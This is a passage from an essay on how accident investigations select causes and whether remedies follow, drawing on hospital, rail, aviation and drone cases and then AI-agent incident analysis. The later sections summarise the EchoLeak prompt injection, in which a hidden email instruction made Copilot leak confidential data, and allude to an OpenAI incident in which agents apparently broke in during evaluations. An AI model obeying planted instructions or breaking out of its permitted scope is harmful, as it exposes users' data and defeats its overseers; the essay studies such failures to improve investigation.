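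Remedies can also be weak for reasons unrelated to labels. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that the stage of devising remedies was comparatively brief and poorly supported. A team that has spent weeks on interviews and has only an afternoon to write recommendations will tend to suggest training, whatever it has called the cause.

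Hospitals protecting themselves aren't the only investigators who look for causes close to the bedside. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compared three Swedish inquiries into a single death. A heart patient had moved to another intensive care unit because beds were short, and a nurse found him lifeless that night. The hospital took four months to investigate, the health regulator 24 and the national accident investigation authority 33. The authority's report ran to 81 pages and the hospital's to 14. Yet all three attributed the death to departures from the norm that were close to it in time and place. The authority had no ward to defend, so self-interest can't fully explain this choice. However, this was one unusual case, and the result may reflect Swedish habits more than investigation in general.

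### Causes that nobody acted on

Critics of root cause analysis often object first to its name. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the term implies a single cause, or very few, and so encourages simple linear stories. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency, warns that calling some factors "causes" may overemphasize them and obscure how the parts of a system fit together. It mentions a proposal to rename the method "systems analysis".

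Peerally and colleagues' own main example suggests that a new name would not be enough. During a routine cataract operation, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The hospital's investigators found two causes, the presence of more than one lens in the operating room and a failed double-check. The hospital then planned a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon in the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, this time having chosen the lens personally.

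The investigators had identified the presence of a second lens in the room as what made the mix-up possible, and they had called it a cause. Yet none of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept that lens out. The hospital failed to act on this cause for some reason other than the lack of a label.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, who had also written the study of accident manuals, examined this gap in *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) by interviewing 22 Swedish investigators from several industries. They found that many investigations ended at "preventable causes", meaning causes that somebody could already see a practical way to fix. Most of the pressures the investigators described came from their organisations, not from mistakes in reasoning.

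Hutchinson's summary of *What you find is not always what you fix* lists pressures on investigators, several of which operate before anyone has named a cause. Investigators ran out of time or money, could not interview people at other companies, or had managers who disliked criticism. One investigator said that an investigation could stop once it had produced about five fixes. Where such pressures are strong, the report may omit a gap entirely, even from its findings, and changing the rules for the statement of cause would not fix that omission.

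Other pressures break the connection after investigators have found the cause:

- **Cost:** some investigators said that it played no part, but others said that organisations chose cheaper remedies, sometimes while waiting for better ones.
- **Authority:** in some cases somebody else decided which recommendations to carry out, and investigators might aim at whatever was easiest to change, such as something within their own organisation.
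- **Feasibility:** investigators preferred remedies that they understood and knew to work, which discouraged them from looking for new ones.

Sometimes the fix came before the investigation, which then lent support to a change the organisation was already considering. No investigator blamed poor methods for these departures from the ideal of fixing what an investigation finds. They also believed that their own investigations followed that ideal, so they were not looking for excuses when they described the departures.

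Lack of authority is a particular problem when the fault is in something the organisation bought. Peerally and colleagues observe that hospitals can't change the products of drug and equipment suppliers, so their investigators may leave out causes that only a supplier could address. Similarly, a business that uses Amazon's Kiro can narrow the agent's permissions but can't retrain the model, so its investigators have an incentive to name permissions as the cause.

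Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of the actions recommended after root cause analyses, so any effect of wording on recommendations shrinks by the time they are acted on. In the construction experiment, the share of responses aimed at people was about 20 percentage points higher with the original report than with the report on the system. If companies had carried out 45% to 70% of both kinds of response, the difference in what they did would have been about 9 to 14 points. The real difference could be larger, because a safety talk is easier to arrange than a new scaffold.

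National investigation boards have to persuade other organisations to act, as the NTSB did with the carmakers. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, followed up 105 railway recommendations that the Swedish board made between 2004 and 2011. The rail safety authority had reported back to the board on each one, usually about six months after the investigation report. It described practically all of them as "considered", which did not necessarily mean that anyone planned to act.

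Cedergren then interviewed 14 people from the board, the safety authority, the track owner and the train operators. He traced the difficulties to two tensions. The organisations disagreed about their own and each other's roles, especially about how far an investigator should be an industry insider. They also had to choose between recommendations about details and about the wider system. The second tension is somewhat related to causal selection, because an investigator who names a worn part as the cause will send recommendations to different people than one who names the regulator. But neither tension would go away if the board moved a gap from its findings into its statement of cause.

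### Whether the remedies reduced harm

Staff at the New York hospital left sponges or other objects inside patients 25 times in eight years, even though each case led to a root cause analysis. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that the errors recurred because the analysis teams proposed the wrong kind of remedy.

They may be right, but the number of cases isn't enough to show that. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases amount to roughly one in every 11,000 operations. Without the analyses, there might still have been 25 cases, or there might have been 50. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often objects were left behind at this hospital and at similar hospitals that responded differently, or at this hospital before and after one particular change.

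Few hospitals measure this. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of how hospital investigators arrive at recommendations, covered 11 articles, and none gave comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers rated 277 actions that their hospitals had carried out. They judged that 47% had made things "much better", 37% had made things "better", and none had made things worse. Managers whose hospitals have just spent money on a remedy are not the best judges of whether it worked, and Peerally and colleagues warn that a badly designed fix can create new risks. For example, an extra check takes a nurse's attention away from something else.

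The grades of "strong" and "weak" do not fill the gap, because they are predictions. Hibbert and colleagues rated how likely each type of remedy was to work, and did not count later injuries. The ranking is sensible, since a connector that fits only the right tube works even when staff are tired. But a weak remedy can be the right one if staff did not know something, and people can find a way round a strong one, causing it to fail.

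*Investigating the investigations* (2026) describes root cause analysis as still the most widely used way of investigating serious harm to patients, in Australia and internationally. If decades of practice have not settled whether these investigations prevent repeat accidents, we should not expect to detect the much smaller effect of one word in their reports.

### Serious gaps and cheap fixes

To estimate the effect of calling something a cause, researchers could take several hundred investigation reports and compare how often gaps were fixed when investigators named them as causes and when they appeared only in the findings. The comparison would be worth making, but it could easily show a large effect where there was none.

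Suppose investigators examine 200 gaps, 100 serious and 100 minor. They name 80 of the serious gaps and 20 of the minor ones as causes. Companies then fix 60% of the serious gaps and 20% of the minor ones, without reading the statements of cause.

| | Serious gaps fixed | Minor gaps fixed | All gaps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a cause | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| Not named as a cause | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

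Companies fixed nearly twice as many of the named gaps as of the unnamed ones, although the labels did not influence their decisions. Seriousness is a confounder because it affects both whether investigators name a gap and whether companies fix it. Companies fixed 60% of serious gaps and 20% of minor ones, whether or not the gaps were named. Researchers who could grade each gap's seriousness without knowing which ones investigators had named would not mistake the overall difference for an effect of naming.

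Fixes that are easy to arrange are harder to deal with, because they can determine which cause gets named. In *Learning from safety events in healthcare*, Pfeiffer and Carroll imagine a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because two products look alike. If the hospital's pharmacists take part in the investigation and work with the manufacturers, the team may name the packaging as the cause and ask for better labels. A team without those contacts is more likely to call it a training problem, since it can arrange training. Pfeiffer and Carroll point out that "lack of training" restates the remedy.

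Their account is theoretical, but it fits what the Swedish investigators said about stopping at preventable causes. If it is right, gaps that investigators name as causes will get fixed more often partly because investigators choose causes they know somebody can fix. Grading the gaps by seriousness would not remove this effect. Researchers would also need to estimate what each repair would have cost, and who had the power to make it, before investigators named a cause.

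Confounding can also hide a real effect. When the NTSB named the missed obstacle in San Antonio as a contributing factor, it did not ask Ford to improve detection, probably because a new federal standard already covered the problem. In a simple count, this would look like a case where the label had no effect. The count could also include fixes without a label, because investigators may leave a gap out of the statement of cause if the company repairs it before the report comes out and it is no longer urgent.

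A randomised experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers could give engineers who maintain AI agents the same facts about a failed run, in the same order, and ask them to spend a fixed budget on repairs. Half of the files would list a missing check as a contributing factor, and the other half would mention it only among the findings. The experiment would need many engineers, since people differ in what they recommend even when they work in the same way. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway examined such differences among accident investigators in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*. It would also help to include some engineers who read only the statement of cause, because a label should influence them most.

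Researchers could run a rougher test on real organisations by comparing how often airlines and regulators adopted a country's recommendations before and after it stopped using the word "causes" in its accident reports, as Australia has. The result would be less certain than an experiment's, because airlines and regulators changed in other ways over the same years, but it would cover real repairs that cost money.

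## Which ways of investigating keep non-causal gaps in view?

Australia's accident investigators stopped using the word "causes", but the NTSB must still name a probable cause for each accident it investigates. According to the historian Galison, American investigators have had that duty since the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. C. O. Miller, who had run the NTSB's aviation safety bureau, criticized this requirement in a paper he gave in 1991, *Down With "Probable Cause"!* He argued that accidents nearly always have several causes and that singling one out draws attention away from the others. He wanted investigators to rely on their findings and recommendations.

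A 2000 review of the NTSB by the research organisation RAND supports part of Miller's case. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) quotes its conclusions at length in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Neither side in a lawsuit can use the Board's report, but people on all sides told RAND that the Board's finding of probable cause gave claimants a "roadmap to liability". RAND also found that the more publicity an accident attracted, the more certainty everyone demanded before calling a cause "probable", which slowed investigations.

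Still, the statement is useful. It is short enough for a newspaper to print in full, and it commits the Board's members to a judgment that others can challenge. Longer explanations are harder to report accurately. Australia's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), told the ATSB that there was "virtually no hope of accurate communication" once a radio bulletin had cut a complex account to a few seconds. The NTSB already publishes the findings that Miller wanted, so the dispute is about whether readers should also get a ranked summary. The two Ford statements suggest that the ranking can vary without explanation.

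### Australia's categories

Until 1983, Australian aviation reports ended with a single cause. At a tribunal hearing that year, the ATSB's predecessor was criticised for naming only a pilot's action. Its investigators then began to list "significant factors", but they usually included a factor only if they were almost certain it had led to the accident. Faults in organisations rarely met that standard. Michael Walker and Kym Bills, who wrote the ATSB's 2008 report, thought readers were likely to pay less attention to anything missing from the list.

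The ATSB now starts with the "safety factor", which is any event or condition that increases risk. It can be something that didn't happen when it should have, such as a pilot not lowering the landing gear. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines three further terms:

- **Contributing factor:** a safety factor without which the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed.
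- **Other factor that increased risk:** a safety factor that does not meet this definition but that investigators consider important enough to report.
- **Safety issue:** a safety factor that could affect future operations and that belongs to an organisation or system, as opposed to one person or one moment.

A safety issue may or may not have contributed to the accident. Walker and Bills illustrate this with a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999.

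| | Safety issue | Not a safety issue |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed | The airline's risk assessment, and its procedures and training for landing on wet runways | Several actions by the flight crew; heavy rain |
| Did not contribute | A runway without grooves; weak procedures for cabin crew in an emergency | The captain's probable tiredness |

Investigators judged that the missing grooves, a design gap, played no part in the overrun. Walker and Bills argue that such a gap can matter more than a contributing factor, because its importance depends on the danger it poses to future flights.

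The category of other factors also includes gaps whose effect investigators can't establish. The ATSB warns that a factor in this category may well have contributed, and that investigators often lacked the evidence to decide. This category would suit failures of AI systems, which often leave poor records. An investigator who had no data from a car's sensors could still report a weakness in the sensors without guessing whether it contributed to the accident.

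"Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%, a threshold that the ATSB borrowed from the United Nations' climate panel. It is stricter than the "more likely than not" of a civil court and looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ATSB applies it to one link at a time, which makes a large difference to distant factors. In the invented crash, suppose there was a 70% chance that a binding standard would have produced a stricter driver monitor. Suppose there was also a 70% chance that the stricter monitor would have alerted the driver in time, and a 70% chance that she would then have reacted. The chance that the standard would have prevented the crash by this route is

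**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34**

An investigator who tested the missing standard directly against the crash would leave it out, because the crash would probably have happened even if the standard had existed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's rule tests each link in the chain between them. Every link passes, so the missing standard is a contributing factor.

This is a generous use of "contributing", and Walker and Bills had a practical reason for it. They write that people often objected to the ATSB's interest in a problem because "it had nothing to do with the accident", and that some organisations said they need not change anything that had not directly contributed. Their account is direct evidence that a label can affect repairs, because their job was to persuade companies to act. But the ATSB gives no figures, and it was defending its method against critics at the time. By stretching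 "contributing" to cover a series of uncertain links, it also tacitly accepts that companies take other factors less seriously.

Australian investigators don't look everywhere either. Walker and Bills advise them not to stray too far from "the paths of contribution", because an investigation is not an audit with unlimited resources. The gaps they report will therefore tend to be close to the ones that contributed.

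### Five hundred drones over a harbour

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 light-show drones from a wharf in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the wind in the show area was more than twice the drones' limit of 15.6 knots. The pilot's readings of 12 to 14 knots came from ground level. The control software displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot didn't know this, and the software had no alert to draw attention to it.

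An alert might have saved many of the drones, although the pilot would have had less than a minute between the first take-off and the swarm moving over the water. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer, Damoda, add one. Damoda had said that an alert was technically possible and that it was considering one for a later version.

The crew had also broken operating limits set by the regulator. The ATSB judged this "not contributory", but included it in the summary and reminded other drone operators how important such limits are, especially over built-up areas. An investigator who reported only causes would have left out the breach. Still, a reminder is a weak remedy, whereas the missing alert received a formal recommendation. The NTSB did more about a gap it had ruled out as a factor, asking for guidelines on the maximum speed of cars like the Fords.

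The ATSB also gives each safety issue its own number, owner and status, so a reader can follow one gap without going back to the accident report. The drone company had accepted the idea of using a single drone to measure the wind at height, but had not added it to the crew's procedures. It has since done so, and the ATSB's *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone* lists the action as closed. The safety issue concerning the company's lack of formal training on the new software was still open when the report came out (ATSB, 2025). In May 2026 another 89 drones were lost at a show over Sydney Harbour. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation, and its notice does not link the loss to the earlier accident.

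Good categories don't guarantee a good investigation. The ATSB already had its present definitions when it investigated an aircraft that ditched off Norfolk Island in 2009, but a television programme and then an Australian Senate committee criticised its report. The ATSB asked the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2014) to review how it had carried out that investigation and two others, and it later reopened the Norfolk Island case.

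### Starting from the hazard

The ATSB begins with an accident and works outwards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the hazard. Her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a loss of control over a hazard, which can happen even when every part works as designed. A "controller" in CAST is any person, organisation or piece of software that is supposed to keep the hazard in check. The analysis has five stages:

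1. Name the hazard and the safety constraints, the rules that the system had to enforce to prevent harm. Set out what happened.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controlled each part and what feedback came back.
3. For each controller, work out what it was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.
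5. Recommend improvements and arrange for someone to check that they work.

The shop's discount email, which reached 2,000 people too many because the planner got a date wrong, can serve as an example. The hazard is that the shop sends an offer to people who should not get it. One constraint is that no mass email may go out until someone or something has compared the recipients with the owner's request. With a few invented details, the third stage might look like this:

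| Controller | What it did | Why that seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Passed on the wrong date | Its instructions did not require it to quote the owner's words |
| Coder | Used the date in the plan | Its instructions were to carry out the plan |
| Verifier | Approved the program | Its instructions were to confirm that the program ran without errors |
| Developer | Assigned nobody to check dates | All the earlier faults had been crashes, which the verifier caught |
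| Shop owner | Let the email go without reviewing it | Ten earlier mailings had gone well, and the system offered no preview |

An evaluator looking for the decisive step would stop at the planner, but a CAST analyst also has to examine the decisions of the developer and the owner, which are not in the agents' log. The analyst also has to record the missing preview. A preview might have made no difference, since the owner could easily have overlooked 2,000 extra names in a long list, but the system could have enforced the constraint at that point and did not.

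The choice of hazard limits what the analyst will find. If the coder had also saved every customer's address in an unprotected file, an analyst studying wrongly sent offers would have no particular reason to look for it. CAST also takes work. The analysis of the shop needs only five rows, but an analysis of OpenAI's break-in would need rows for the on-call staff, the people who approved the restart, the monitoring team and the designers of the test, and the analyst would have to interview most of them.

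In 2014, Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson compared three methods by applying each to a train derailment at Grayrigg in north-west England. They used the ATSB's model, a diagramming method called AcciMap, and STAMP, the theory of accidents behind CAST. All three could represent the wider system. The ATSB's model and AcciMap gave more compact diagrams, while STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly. Underwood and Waterson did all three analyses themselves, so their comparison gives little evidence about whether separate teams using one method would agree.

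### England's hospitals

England's National Health Service has tried to change which events get investigated as well as how. Under its old framework, hospitals had to investigate every "serious incident", usually by root cause analysis and within 60 working days. In 2022 NHS England published a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, and most hospitals switched to it from autumn 2023. The new framework has no "serious incident" category. Instead, each hospital plans which kinds of event to study in depth, based on how much it expects to learn, and can use a quicker method, such as a team discussion, for the rest.

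Investigators look at how people, tools, tasks and surroundings interact, and describe "areas for improvement" before anyone decides on a remedy. This makes it easier for them to report a gap that did not harm the patient. A hospital can also examine several near misses together, which may reveal a weakness that no single case would. However, a gap outside the hospital's chosen priorities may get only a brief discussion, or none.

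It will be difficult to tell whether the new approach makes patients safer. Hospitals now investigate a different selection of events, and the health service replaced its national reporting system at about the same time, so figures from before and after can't be compared. Staff may well prefer the new approach, but decades of root cause analysis established little about repeat accidents, so their preference should not be used in place of injury counts.

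### Recording a missing safeguard in an AI system

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods of this kind to AI agents. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
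- **Contextual factors** come from a particular use, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The email is the contextual factor, and Copilot's possible failure to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's is the cognitive error. The system factors are that the scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output. An investigator who follows the scheme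 has to consider the missing filter even after finding the attacker's email and the model's mistake.

A missing filter leaves no entry in a log, so investigators need documents as well. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how each version of a system was built and what changed between versions. They also want developers to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and written reasoning, along with details of each tool and the access it gave. An incident report would contain the less sensitive parts, and investigators could ask for the rest. At present, this depends largely on developers' goodwill. Some delete their logs after 30 days, and certain customers can arrange for the developer to keep none.

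The scheme is weaker on decisions by managers. OpenAI's restart of its evaluations on 7 July was not part of the agents' training, code, task or tools, so an investigator would have to add a category for it. Ezell and colleagues allow for this, since they do not claim their list is complete. They also say investigators can use the scheme for hazards, which would let someone record a gap before it caused an incident. But unlike the ATSB, they have no separate category for a gap that was found during an investigation and turned out not to matter.

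A more recent proposal from medicine, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), builds on the meetings where surgeons review deaths and complications. Reviewers follow an AI system's advice from the patient's records to the screen, the clinician and the treatment, and ask where risk entered or spread. They classify each case by what exposed the weakness, how the AI or the people using it created the risk, how it affected care, and what the hospital should do.

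In one illustrative case, a new patient asks her doctor to renew a prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug, from a bottle labeled 10 milligrams a day. People with arthritis normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. The AI system recommends renewing the daily dose. A reviewer looking for a single cause could blame the label, the incomplete records, the AI or a doctor who accepted its advice. Mui and colleagues list the first three in their classification, then propose an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, with a pharmacist to review high-risk renewals. The check would also catch the mistake if a doctor made it without AI.

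Two parts of Mui and colleagues' scheme make omissions harder to miss. The clinician who reports a case writes down the "expected safe output", which is what the system should have said, including any warning or refusal. If an investigator can then reconstruct the event in more detail, which the scheme encourages but doesn't require, the record also covers whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem and, if so, why it didn't. The scheme also treats a missing log or an unknown model version as a possible weakness in its own right, so someone can be assigned to fix a missing log by a deadline even though it can't have caused a poisoning.

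The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. Two reviewers classified five cases in four ways each and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had co-written the paper, and the cases were short and had fairly obvious errors. A better test would have people who didn't work on the paper classify messy records from real hospitals. Neither proposal settles who should investigate, which was METR's main concern when it called for independent inquiries.

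### Priorities, responsibility and hindsight

A company that receives an unranked list of thirty factors may fix the three cheapest and declare the matter closed. The ATSB accepts that investigators sometimes make more recommendations than anyone can deal with, so it ranks safety issues as critical, significant or minor according to the risk they pose to future operations. It makes a formal recommendation only when it thinks the organisation concerned has not done enough.

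The Bangkok overrun shows how this ranking can differ from a ranking of causes. Young and colleagues complained in 2005 that the ATSB had underplayed the most critical event, the captain's last-moment decision to cancel a go-around (an aborted landing). The ATSB replied that it had found no wider reason for that decision. It had traced four other crew actions to training and procedures that could affect later flights. Both sides may be right, since the captain's decision may best explain the overrun while the airline could do more about its training than about that decision.

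Another worry is that explanations about "the system" excuse individuals. After a plane crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, in 2005, the ATSB listed weaknesses in CASA's oversight among the contributing factors, and CASA made the opposite complaint, that the method was biased towards blaming organisations. According to AeroSafety World (2008), two independent assessments found most of CASA's criticism unwarranted. One was by the state coroner, who did question whether anyone could measure human behaviour against a threshold as precise as 66%. The coroner held the captain primarily responsible for the crash but still thought it necessary to examine the pressures on him. DCN's *Human factors are not sidelined*, which discusses a ship that hit two tugs in Tasmania, similarly argues that studying the bridge's design and the crew's training does not dilute anyone's accountability.

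Australian transport investigators can leave blame to others because police, regulators and courts run their own inquiries. ATSB reports are inadmissible in civil and criminal proceedings and do not name individuals. AI companies often face no parallel inquiry, so a blameless account may be the only one. Such an account can also become evasive, as when OpenAI attributed its agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". A careful systems analysis would say who was responsible for each control and who decided to go without any that were missing. Mui and colleagues come close to this by requiring an accountable owner for every corrective action.

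Hindsight is harder to deal with. Once 2,000 people have received the wrong email, a date check looks essential, but beforehand the developer could have added a hundred other checks that looked just as sensible. James Reason, the psychologist whose accident model the ATSB adapted, suspected as early as 1997 that the search for distant causes had gone too far. The ATSB tells its investigators to stop when they reach something that no organisation could practicably change. It also requires evidence from the accident itself. The ATSB accepted that many experts might suspect poor cooperation between the pilots at Lockhart River, but without a cockpit voice recording it had too little evidence to list this as a factor.

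Neither rule shows whether a missing safeguard would have been worth having before the accident. That depends on how often it would have helped and how often it would have got in the way. Crash investigators can seldom find this out, but the shop's developer could run the date check on the logs of the last 1,000 mailings and count how many bad and good emails it would have stopped.
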